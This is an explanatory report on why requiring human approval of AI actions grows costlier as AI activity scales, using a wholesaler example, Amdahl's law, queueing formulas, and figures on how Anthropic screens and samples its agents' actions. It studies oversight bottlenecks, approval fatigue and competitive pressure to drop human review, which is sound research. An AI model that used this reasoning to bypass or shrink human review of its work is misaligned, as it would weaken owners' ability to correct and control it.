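# Human attention as a bottleneck whose cost grows as AI systems do more

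## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

People who put an AI system to work usually want some say over what it does. This takes time, because someone must read what the system proposes, understand it and decide. The work that AI systems do can multiply within a few years, but people will have no more hours in the day to review it. Several writers on AI safety and governance therefore argue that requiring human approval holds people back more as AI does more, so those who insist on it fall further behind rivals who drop the requirement. The argument covers business, war and politics, and if it holds, it does so even when every AI system obeys the people it works for.

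Suppose two wholesalers own equally capable AI systems, which set prices, choose suppliers and sign contracts. Both systems faithfully do what their firm wants. The first firm requires a manager to approve each significant decision, and the second lets its system act. The manager spends twelve minutes on each decision, so she gets through 40 in an eight-hour day. At first each system prepares 40 significant decisions a day, the firms do equally well, and the approval rule costs the first firm one salary. Then better software lets each system prepare 400. The second firm carries out all of them, while the first still carries out 40. When the number reaches 4,000, the first firm acts on one decision in a hundred, although its manager works as hard and as well as before. To keep pace, the firm would have to hire 99 more managers, or she would have to spend about seven seconds on each decision.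 These figures are invented, and the gap in profit would be smaller than the gap in decisions, since a sensible manager takes the most valuable ones first, but the gap still widens as the systems improve, even if neither firm changes its rule.

In this report, an AI system's owner is the person, firm or state it acts for. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its owner wants, even if it makes mistakes or misreads the owner's wishes. Throughput is the amount of work a system or group of systems completes in a given time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across several organisations, uses the word in this sense and lists throughput too high for humans to review as a main cause of oversight failure.

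Owners give attention in two ways that are easily confused. Approval is a human decision to let a particular action or piece of work go ahead, as when the wholesaler's manager approves a contract. Deliberation is human thinking and discussion about what to want and which aims to pursue, as when the wholesaler's board asks whether the firm should sell abroad at all. Each action needs its own approval, so the total grows with the number of actions unless the owner lets some go ahead without approval. Deliberation need not grow in the same way. A board that has settled on an aim doesn't have to settle on it again because the system now signs a hundred times as many contracts, though a faster business may bring new questions to the board sooner.

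Approval here means examining a decision closely enough to catch a bad one. Much of what passes for approval falls short of that. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that users commonly click through prompt after prompt so that an agent can carry on, no longer looking closely at what they let through, and calls this "approval fatigue". The manager who spends seven seconds on a contract keeps up with the rival firm but controls very little.

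### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Human review capacity, meaning the human time available in a period for examining AI work at the required depth, is roughly constant.
2. AI activity can grow by orders of magnitude, that is, tenfold and then tenfold again.
3. Staying in charge of that activity uses human attention in proportion to how much of it there is.
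4. Rivals can do without this use of attention and let their AI systems act unexamined.
5. An owner who falls behind such rivals loses influence, whether in the form of market share, military strength or political weight.

The conclusion is that the cost of human control grows with AI activity instead of staying a fixed overhead. A firm that spends one per cent of its revenue on auditors every year has a fixed overhead. It can plan for the expense, and a slightly more efficient firm can afford it indefinitely. By contrast, the number of decisions the wholesaler forgoes each day under its unchanged approval rule rises from none to 360 and then to 3,960.

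The first three premises show only that owners will have to wait, hire, or look less carefully. If the law required every wholesaler to employ a manager like the one in the example, all of them would be slow and none would lose customers to another because of it. Premise 4 is needed to show that delay is a disadvantage, and premise 5 to show that the disadvantage matters to anyone beyond the firm's shareholders.

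Premise 1 is stronger than necessary. Firms can hire and train reviewers, but the argument still holds as long as reviewing capacity grows much more slowly than the work. Naito (2026) proves a result of this kind in *Flow-by-Flow* for institutions such as patent offices and courts. If the load on reviewers grows at a compound rate and their capacity grows by only a constant amount each year, the load eventually exceeds the capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start.

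Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. The head of a large company does not read ten times as many documents when sales rise tenfold. She sets rules, delegates and looks into unusual cases, and an owner of AI systems might do the same. The premise is nearly true by definition for an owner who insists on approving every significant action, but much less plausible for deliberation. So the argument in its plain form counts against approving every significant action as a way of staying in charge. Whether it counts against other ways depends on how much attention they need as the work grows.

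### Why obedient AI does not remove the problem

Intent alignment determines what an AI system tries to do, but it doesn't shorten the time a person takes to read a contract. If the owner tells an obedient system to wait for a signature, it waits, and the owner's instruction causes the delay. A rival's system is also obedient, so the rival can move faster without its system betraying it.

Some owners should stop requiring a manager's signature on the system's decisions. An owner who is sure that the system reliably does what she wants, and sure of what she wants, gives up little by letting it act alone. The argument applies to the extent that owners lack either certainty and want to keep reviewing the system's work. An owner may be unable to confirm that the system is aligned with her intent, and reading its work is one of the few ways to check. Even an aligned system can make mistakes. Some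 decisions also depend on preferences that the owner has not yet formed. If the system proposes dropping a supplier the firm has used for thirty years, the firm may have no settled preference for it to follow, and the manager works out what the firm wants by looking at the case.

The argument also challenges the strategy-stealing assumption, a hope that many people attach to obedient AI. The assumption is that people with aligned AI can gain money, power and other flexible influence as well as any rival by using the same strategies. But an owner who wants to approve their AI's actions cannot copy a strategy that works because no human slows it down.

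### Where the idea comes from

The worry that machines act too fast for people to control them is older than the worry about competition. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, observed that machines can be faster than people at a task without being cleverer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, and that "the very slowness of our human actions" may then undo human control. He was concerned with danger, and did not treat control as a burden that one party might take on and another avoid.

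Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, supplied the idea that attention has a price. Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, treated attention as the scarce resource of modern organisations. He used his neighbours' rabbits to explain this, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of those who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon also argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends work out the true price of a newspaper, including the hours they spent reading it, and the answer usually alarmed them.

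Caulfield (2018), in notes posted under the title of Simon's lecture, quotes an example from Simon that is close to the wholesaler's problem. A foreign office's teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity, but apparently no one asked whether the foreign minister could get through the extra paper. At the same session, the political scientist Karl Deutsch pointed out that paying attention involves a series of steps: noticing the right thing, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. An AI system can take over several of these, but an owner who wants to approve decisions cannot hand over choosing the response.

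Simon thought a computer could reduce the demand on people's attention if it absorbed more information than it produced. An AI system meets this condition when it handles a thousand messages and reports on three, but not when it produces a thousand proposals for people to sign. His account doesn't consider competition from a rival, such as another foreign office, that has stopped reading its dispatches.

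That rival appeared in 2011, in a correspondence between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky proposed that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route while a person does the driving (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn asked whether groups running competing systems of this sort would not face "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time a system spent idle, for example "waiting for next human interaction". Karnofsky agreed, but said this "doesn't seem very relevant to me". He expected the first reckless group with such a system to use it to take control of the world straight away, which would leave no long contest in which small delays could add up. The pressure Tallinn described depends on such a contest, between rivals close enough in strength that speed decides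 the outcome.

Karnofsky published the proposal in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk; *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. He distinguished a "tool", which works out the best action and reports it, from an "agent", which works out the best action and performs it. Since almost all existing software can run as a tool, he thought advanced AI should by default do so too, with humans deciding what to do about its reports. Some people had objected that teams would build agents to outrace other teams. He answered that anyone who did this would be ignoring common sense about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that security measures were the way to stop them. He also thought people could drop particular steps of human review, such as those for collecting more data, once experience had shown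 that the process worked.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that ordinary competition would be enough to turn tools into agents, even without greed or carelessness. The essay argues that agents learn better than tools and are worth more economically, and the economic argument concerns human attention. In one example, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision made by a high-frequency trading program. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, a limit a trading firm cannot accept. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that don't speed up limit the whole process. Gwern concludes that "as the AI gets better, the gain from replacing the human increases greatly." The gain may even justify using an AI that is worse than the human in many respects,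 provided that it is cheaper or faster.

Gwern's other cases support slightly different points. In the US drone programme, the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its aircraft, and Gwern sees signs that operational pressure was leading the pilots it had to approve actions without real scrutiny. This is a shortage of attention in Simon's sense. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans picked among moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 human errors, even mouse slips, increasingly decided games. Such errors are a separate reason for removing people, one that would apply even if their involvement took no time. Trading and chess are also unusually well suited to replacing people with agents, since both consist of quick rounds with a clear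 score. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents elsewhere, but insists that the pressure towards it will remain.

Eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, a contributor to the online discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* judged that Gwern's prediction seemed to be winning, because developers were turning text-generating systems into agents as fast as they could. That supports the view that people want to buy agents, but it doesn't measure how much an owner loses by keeping a person in the loop.

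*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent statement of the argument, has the same gap. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, with no AI revolt. One mechanism is competitive pressure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write that firms that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against firms that hand substantial control to AI systems, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". They expect states that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation to face similar pressure from other states. They say explicitly that obedient systems would not prevent this, since the drift away from human interests can continue while each system follows its goals. They also see that rules requiring oversight might fail, because the more value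 such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. If the cost of approval does rise with AI activity, that incentive rises too.

But Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how large the disadvantage is, how fast it grows or in which industries it would be fatal. They also combine two sources of it, since they expect AI to make decisions that are better as well as faster, and only the difference in speed has to do with the time that approval takes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, says that oversight can impose significant costs on those who deploy agents and undermine the autonomy that made the agents worth having, but it also leaves open how large those costs are.

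Newer work develops the first three premises in more detail than the last two. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a prediction by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. It also argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. Naito supplies equations but warns that the basic constraint is an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The equations add nothing to what Gwern and Kulveit's group wrote about competition, because a patent office that falls behind on its applications does not lose them to another office that has stopped reading them.

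## Is human attention fixed while AI activity grows?

Premises 1 and 2 set a roughly constant amount of human review against AI activity that can grow tenfold and then tenfold again. Naito puts the relation between the two in one line. Let V be the number of items that people have to review in a period, L the reviewer time that each item needs at the required depth, and C the review capacity. People can properly examine everything that reaches them only if

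V × L ≤ C

The review load is V × L. For the wholesaler's manager, C is 480 minutes a day. When the system prepares 400 contracts that need twelve minutes each, the load is 4,800 minutes, and she has time for a tenth of it.

The firm might let the remaining contracts through unread, and the problem could then fail to show up in its records. Suppose one contract in twenty is bad and the manager spots every bad one she reads. When the system prepares 40 contracts a day, she reads them all and stops two. When it prepares 4,000, 200 are bad, but she still reads 40 and stops about two. Naito points out that institutions correct themselves in response to the errors they see, and this firm sees no more errors than before, although about 198 bad contracts now go out every day.

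### Which parts of capacity can grow

Capacity depends on how many people review, how many hours each can give, and how deeply they can examine things in that time. The number of people is the easiest to raise, because organisations can hire, train or move staff from other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how AI agents have changed research at the company, reports that recorded human effort on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September. Some of the growth came from new hires and some from researchers who switched fields. Safety research differs from reviewing agents' work, but the figure shows how quickly a rich company can direct people to something it cares about. Switching has a limit, though, because a programmer who goes from reviewing one day a week to five increases her reviewing time fivefold but then has no working days left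 to add.

A reviewer can add only so many hours. Someone who reviews for eight hours a day could at most triple that, and would review poorly in the extra hours. Naito bases the upper limit of a reviewer's capacity on the known limits of attention, working memory (what a person can hold in mind at once) and sustained vigilance, and adds that fatigue or overload can reduce capacity further. An institution could find its own limit by plotting errors, such as missed defects and approvals it later reversed, against daily workload, and then keep the workload below the point where errors start to climb.

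Training and tools help mainly by reducing L. An experienced patent examiner recognises a familiar kind of claim, and software that highlights the changed clauses of a contract lets a lawyer skip the unchanged ones. Neither training nor such software lets a person stay alert for longer. AI tools that do the reviewing themselves are different because they might improve as fast as the systems they check.

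Without such help, people who spend less time on each item examine it less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Boards and legislatures have a further difficulty because their members decide together, so adding members doesn't add hours. A board that meets six times a year for five hours has 30 hours a year, whether it has eight members or sixteen, and the larger board may settle less in that time because more people want to speak. Committees can do preparatory work, but the full board still has to weigh their recommendations. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a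 new technology, and that this may not speed up when AI progress does. They acknowledge that rapid progress could also spur politicians to act, and that better AI forecasting could help institutions adapt.

Boards and legislatures mostly deliberate, so for them V is the number of questions that AI activity raises and no existing policy settles.

### When a compounding load overtakes capacity

Naito's proposition, that a compounding load eventually overtakes a capacity that grows by a constant amount each year, comes with an equation for when this happens. Let g be the yearly growth rate of the load, s the ratio of capacity to load at the start, and a the yearly addition to capacity as a fraction of what the office began with. The load catches up with capacity after t years, where

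(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Because the load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load will overtake the capacity of an office that starts with some to spare, and will do so only once. Extra capacity does little to delay this. If capacity stays constant, multiplying it by k at the start delays the crossing by ln k / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the load's annual growth rate. When the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity delays the crossing by 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent has the same effect as multiplying capacity by twenty, a delay of 11.4 years.

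Steady hiring also delays the point at which the load exceeds capacity, but doesn't prevent it. If the load grows 30 per cent a year, an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and never hires again is full after 2.6 years. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it lasts about 3.9 years, and if it adds a fifth, about five and a half. Cutting the load's growth to 15 per cent a year nearly doubles the time left in an office of constant size, however much spare capacity it has, and if the growth stops, the load never overtakes capacity. For this reason Naito recommends that patent offices, courts and journals limit and price what they take in, instead of relying on more reviewers.

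The result fails if capacity compounds at least as fast as the load. If the load grows 30 per cent a year, 100 reviewers would have to become 130 after one year and 1,379 after ten. A firm that profits from each contract after paying for its review can afford to hire them, because its income grows with the number of contracts. The supply of qualified people is a tighter limit. One fast-growing company might recruit at this pace for several years by hiring reviewers from elsewhere, but all companies cannot do this at once.

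The proposition also doesn't show when any real institution will be overwhelmed. The inequality is uncalibrated and the 30 per cent is illustrative, so the 2.6 and 11.4 years are worked examples, not forecasts. The argument applies only to institutions that can't control how much work arrives, such as a patent office, which has to take whatever applicants file. Naito excludes hospitals whose doctors use AI to help with diagnosis because the number of patients limits the number of cases.

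In this respect, the owner of an AI system is more like the hospital than the patent office. The wholesaler can limit its system to 40 contracts a day so that the load never exceeds capacity, but the firm then loses the work it could have done. If the system's potential output grows by 30 per cent a year and the firm accepts only what its manager can examine, after ten years it uses about seven per cent of that potential. Similarly, Naito proves that if demand compounds, a patent office that caps its intake can keep its backlog within bounds only if the share of applications it admits falls towards zero. As the potential load grows, the owner therefore forgoes more work, which does harm only if rivals do that work and gain from it, as premises 4 and 5 assume.

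### How fast AI activity is growing

AI companies offer some of the most concrete figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers several topics, including how well the company oversees its own agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If people spent ten seconds reviewing each decision, a billion would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for more than 17,000 reviewers.

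Unlike a count for one month, OpenAI's figures give a growth rate, though only from one month to the next. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, double that of September. Growth of 62 per cent a month would multiply use more than three-hundredfold in a year, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from it. Spending is also an imperfect measure of work, since the same task costs more on a more expensive model.

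Computing power sets one limit on this growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 newsletter, which estimated that demand for tokens, the units in which language models read and write text, was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If so, AI activity will for a time grow more slowly than users would like. Companies can ease this limit by building data centres, but they can't increase the supply of experienced reviewers in the same way.

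Growth has also been uneven across users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports how long Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked without human intervention. The median step lasted around 45 seconds and stayed fairly stable, but the longest one in a thousand steps nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Over this period, a small group of users handed over much longer stretches of work, while the typical user stepped in about as often as before.

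Japan's surge in patent applications in December 2025 is weak evidence of compound growth, although at first sight it fits the argument better than any other surge outside the AI companies. Applicants filed 30,507 patent applications in November and 82,188 in December, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). Naito notes that the trade press linked the jump to drafting with AI. But from July to October, filings of patents and utility models (a simpler form of protection) were lower than a year earlier, and December alone accounts for nearly all of the year's increase. The EU-Japan Centre reports that applications from abroad rose by only 1.5 per cent over the year, so the December surge was almost entirely domestic.

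The surge did not visibly overwhelm the examiners either. Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report For 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official figures, describes examination times and registration rates as stable. This is only weak evidence that examiners are keeping up, because the office examines an application when the applicant requests it, and many of December's filings may not have reached an examiner yet.

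The change is broader in preprints, the papers that researchers post before peer review. In a study of more than two million preprints that Naito cites, authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 24 and 89 per cent, depending on their field and background. The proposition requires continuing growth, though, and this is a rise in level. An author who writes 89 per cent more after adopting a model doesn't automatically write another 89 per cent more the following year, and a one-off doubling of reviewers would absorb the whole increase. Growth would compound only if each new generation of models raised output again. Before anyone could find out whether that would happen, the preprint server arXiv responded to the volume in 2026 by limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. Under such a limit, submissions can grow only as fast as the number of people who submit.

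### Activity and the oversight gap

Agents, tokens and filings measure activity, while V counts the items that people have to review. Connecting them requires knowing how much human review a given amount of activity needs. Chan and colleagues offer terms for this in AI R&D, the research and engineering that goes into building new AI systems. By their definition, people have oversight of this work to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking what the AI produces for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, and the oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight people achieve.

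They treat oversight capacity (the available expertise, staff and tools) as a separate quantity, because an organisation may have the capacity but leave it unused, to save money or through neglect. So a company can satisfy V × L ≤ C and still have an oversight gap. The wholesaler's manager might have time to read every contract but leave half unread.

More AI activity can widen or narrow the oversight gap. Automated researchers produce more experiments and code for people to check, and if progress speeds up, each decision about what to build next may matter more. A company that needs fewer researchers may also keep fewer people who know the systems well enough to find a fault. On the other hand, AI systems may eventually make fewer errors than people do, and they leave much fuller records of their work. Companies can also monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Automation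 also frees researchers' time for oversight, though Chan and colleagues warn that companies may spend that time on making their systems more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight.

They don't estimate the size of the gap, and they note that little is known about how often human reviewers miss AI errors. Among other things, they propose that companies track the share of AI-produced work that later turns out to be defective, broken down by how much oversight it received. Without such data, a rise in the number of agents shows only that the gap could be widening.

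### Actions are not decisions

An agent that renames a function throughout a large program may edit a thousand files, but a person only has to decide whether to rename it. A million file edits may contain only ten choices that a person needs to make. In that case, counting edits overstates the review load by a factor of 100,000, and a manager needs time only for the ten choices.

Anthropic's figures show how far AI activity can exceed human review. Software screens each of its agents' actions before it takes effect, and Mint reports that in August 2026 it blocked about 21,000 out of a billion, or one in 47,000. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it selects roughly 100,000 transcripts, the records of what an agent did, for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most pressing cases to people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now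 leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people see roughly one in every one or two million this way. The engineers who assign the agents work also supervise them, so the agents receive far more human attention than the review of these 50 cases. Still, the company evidently runs its agents without people reading every one of a billion decisions a month.

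It's less clear whether only 50 cases a week need a person. Anthropic sends its staff the highest-priority cases, and the cut-off may reflect how many they have time for. If activity doubled and the number stayed at 50, the work might contain no more hard cases than before, or people might be missing half of them. Someone would have to check a sample of the transcripts that never reached a person to find out which.

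Someone or something also has to find the ten choices among the million edits. Naito counts this sorting as part of the time each item takes, because a reviewer has to work out what kind of item it is before she can judge it. At one second per edit, a person would need 278 hours for the sorting alone. The objection therefore depends on software that sorts well and an owner with good reason to trust it.

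AI can also give people more choices to make. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) describes engineers who asked an AI tool for a moderately complicated feature and received long answers with alternative versions, optional settings and extra helper functions. Their effort then went into deciding which of several plausible versions suited the rest of their system, instead of writing code. Garousi concludes that such tools increase the number of small decisions in each task. The evidence is thin, since it comes from Garousi's own fieldwork and eight sources found in the summer of 2025, seven of them blogs and similar pieces by practitioners. Still, it shows why the ratio of choices to actions needn't always be tiny.

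Suppose, even so, that only one action in 100,000 needs a person. Whether this disposes of the problem depends on how the number of choices changes as activity grows. If the share stays at one in 100,000, the choices grow exactly as fast as the actions, and the distinction works like a very large one-off cut in the load. The formula for constant capacity gives the time that such a cut buys:

| Yearly growth of the load | Doubling capacity | Cutting the load by 95% | Reviewing one action in 100,000 |
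|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 years | 11.4 years | 44 years |
| Doubling | 1 year | 4.3 years | 17 years |
| Tenfold | 4 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |

If AI activity grows 30 per cent a year, the distinction delays the problem for longer than most firms plan ahead. If activity grows tenfold every year, the delay is five years. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how long each order of magnitude of growth takes, which Premise 2 does not specify.

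The share could also fall as activity grows, and if it falls fast enough, the load never reaches capacity. This is likely when growth means more of the same. A wholesaler whose system signs a hundred times as many contracts with familiar suppliers on familiar terms may face hardly any new choices, because one policy on late deliveries covers every contract. It's less likely when the system takes on new kinds of work. If it expands into forty countries, the firm has to deal with different laws, customs and suppliers in each, and may not yet know what it wants in any of them. Some of the resulting choices need a manager's approval, and others go to the board, which still has its 30 hours a year.

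## How much does waiting for approval cost as AI speeds up?

Even an owner with enough reviewers has to wait for them. Suppose two competing wholesalers each take four hours to turn a customer's order into a contract with a supplier. At each firm, an AI system spends 228 minutes comparing suppliers, negotiating and drafting, and a manager then spends twelve minutes, or 5 per cent of the total, approving the result. Later both systems become ten times faster, and the second firm lets its system handle approval as well, so its contracts take 24 minutes. At the first firm, the system takes 22.8 minutes and the manager still takes twelve, for a total of 34.8 minutes, 1.45 times as long as at the second.

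Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs running on many processors, gives the general result. Let the human share, h, be the fraction of a task's original duration that human approval takes up. Let the speed-up, s, be how many times faster the machine part runs than it did at the start. If the whole task originally took one unit of time, with human approval it now takes

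h + (1 − h)/s

A rival whose AI also does the approval step needs only 1/s. Dividing the owner's time by the rival's gives

1 + h(s − 1)

For the four-hour contract, where h is 5 per cent, this works out as follows:

| Speed-up | Time with human approval | Time with AI approval | Ratio | Approval as a share of the owner's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 minutes | 240 minutes | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34.8 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.45 | 34% |
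| 100 | 14.3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 5.95 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 12.2 minutes | 14 seconds | about 51 | 98% |

The manager spends twelve minutes approving a contract in every row, but that time grows relative to the rival's as AI speeds up. At high speeds, each doubling of the speed-up nearly doubles the ratio.

The first firm's own speed-up can't exceed 1/h, or twenty times, because every contract takes at least twelve minutes. As *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) notes, a computer program can run more than about a hundred times faster only if an extremely small share of its work stays slow. To make contracts a hundred times faster, the manager would have to approve each in at most 2.4 minutes, even if the rest took no time. In Gwern's trading example the human share is a half, so a tenfold speed-up makes the firm 5.5 times slower than a rival without the overseer.

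The formula assumes that approval is the only step that stays slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) lists other steps that AI cannot shorten by thinking faster, such as laboratory experiments, clinical trials and shipping. Suppose a fifth of the four hours goes on a credit check that neither wholesaler can speed up. At a hundredfold speed-up, the first firm then takes 1.24 times as long as its rival, and the ratio never exceeds 1.25 however fast the systems become. The relative delay from approval therefore grows without limit only where AI can speed up every other step, which is nearly true of trading but not of drug development.

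Many tasks also don't run in strict sequence. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) applies Amdahl's law to chip design. Making a fifth of the work twenty times faster makes the whole only 1.235 times faster, but Wang cautions that real design steps overlap. A manager who reads the early clauses of a contract while the system drafts the later ones adds less than twelve minutes to the total.

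### How queues lengthen the delay

So far the manager has started on each contract as soon as it arrived. In practice she may be busy with another one, and the time that approval takes then includes the wait. For one reviewer, with items arriving at random and reviews varying randomly in length, the average time from an item's arrival to her decision is

1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items she can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. Take a reviewer who can do ten an hour, at an average of six minutes each. If five items arrive an hour, each takes twelve minutes on average to get through. With nine arrivals an hour it takes one hour, and with 9.9 it takes ten hours. Only the last six minutes of those ten hours are examination. If ten or more arrive every hour, the average never settles, because the queue keeps growing.

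So an owner can have enough capacity to examine everything (V × L ≤ C) and still wait more than a working day for each decision. To avoid this, the owner has to leave reviewers idle part of the time. With five arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle for half the day.

The ratio from Amdahl's law is also too low when approvals queue, because the law treats approval time as constant. Suppose a task takes two hours, including six minutes for approval, and the reviewer receives 0.9 items an hour, so hardly anything waits. The agents then become ten times faster and start new tasks without waiting for decisions on the old ones, so nine items arrive an hour. The machine part of each task now takes 11.4 minutes, and approval takes an hour, including the wait. A rival that uses AI approval finishes in twelve minutes, so the owner takes 5.95 times as long, compared with 1.45 times if there were no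 queue.

Waits also grow when review times vary more. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human attention as a queue in which the wait before a review is the product of three factors: how close the reviewer is to full capacity, how much review times vary, and how long the average review takes. In the example with nine arrivals an hour, if every review took exactly six minutes, the average item would take 33 minutes from arrival to the end of its review, instead of an hour.

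AI can increase this variation. Most drafts are quick to check, but a few contain errors that people miss and later spend a long time repairing. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the wait can therefore lengthen even while the average time people spend on a task falls. Suppose AI cuts that average from six minutes to five, but 19 tasks in 20 need two minutes and the other needs 62. With five arrivals an hour, the average wait before someone starts on a task rises from six minutes to 14. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, it falls from 114 minutes to about 75, because close to full capacity the saved minute matters more than the added variation. These numbers are invented and Bartolucci and Vivo's result is theoretical, but it shows why an owner can't infer the delay from the average review time.

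Sharing a queue among several reviewers greatly reduces delays. If ten people who each do ten reviews an hour share 90 arrivals an hour, the wait and review together take about ten minutes per item on average, compared with an hour for a single reviewer who receives nine. A large firm whose reviewers can stand in for one another therefore loses less time than a small one at the same workload per person. The ten reviewers still cannot handle more than 100 items an hour.

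Whether a wait is too long depends on the action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human operator with the time before the action becomes harder to undo. If no operator can review the action within that time, the framework treats it as refused. When there is more to review than reviewers can handle, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* requires the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. These rules preserve human control, but refusing actions and slowing or pausing agents mean that less work gets done.

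AI reviewers, by contrast, start almost at once. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that on the code-hosting site GitHub, the median delay before the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different AI products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same one. These figures don't show how soon the code was approved, but they suggest that a rival using AI approval would rarely have to wait for a reviewer.

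### Running agents in parallel

An owner can reply that waiting costs little if other agents are working in the meantime. While the manager reads one contract, the system can negotiate the next ten. Researchers who study how people control robots have a measure for this, called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from how long a robot works usefully on its own and how long a person then has to attend to it. For AI agents the formula becomes

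agents per person = 1 + unattended time / attention time

If an agent works unattended for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can run 11 agents. Each completes a job every 33 minutes, so the person approves 20 jobs an hour. A rival who skips approval needs ten agents to complete 20 jobs an hour. Requiring approval here costs the owner one extra agent and one salary, and adds three minutes to each job.

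If the agents become ten times faster, they work for three minutes and then need three minutes of attention, so one person can run only two of them. The person still approves 20 jobs an hour, because each approval takes three minutes however long the agent worked beforehand. The rival's ten agents complete 200 in the same hour. Running agents in parallel makes the delay less noticeable but doesn't raise the limit on approvals. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can increase the time it works unattended. The formula would then allow one person to run more robots, although the person would approve no more jobs.

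Actual fan-out is lower than the formula suggests if people need more attention time when they have more agents. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide attention time into deciding which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing among eleven robots takes longer than choosing among two, and recalling each robot's situation takes longer when the situations differ more. Their users also intervened before a robot got stuck, because they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust it to cope. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots in simulated searches levelled off at about eight.

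Developers who run AI coding agents report similar or lower numbers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at a research organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most had never run more than eight, though one described handing small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. A developer who ran five or six said he was answering questions or redirecting agents almost all the time, as the formula predicts for someone at full capacity.

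Better tools can help one person supervise more agents. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a system that planned the division of work, kept a record of each session and showed which agents needed help. In short coding tasks, the developers completed assigned tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate than without the system, and supervised one more agent at peak on average. But they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. The system made the work easier to track, but the developers still had to judge whether the code was right.

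Working in parallel also doesn't reduce delay when each step depends on the one before. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that adding AI agents to a team helped most when the parts of a task were independent, and made almost no difference when each part had to wait for the one before it. Similarly, if a contract needs ten successive approvals and each takes an hour, the customer waits at least ten hours, however many other contracts the firm completes meanwhile.

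Deliberation can cause the same kind of delay without using much attention. If a board meets every two months, a question waits a month on average, and any work that depends on the answer waits too. If the board is deciding whether to sell abroad, the system can continue with domestic contracts, but the foreign business cannot start.

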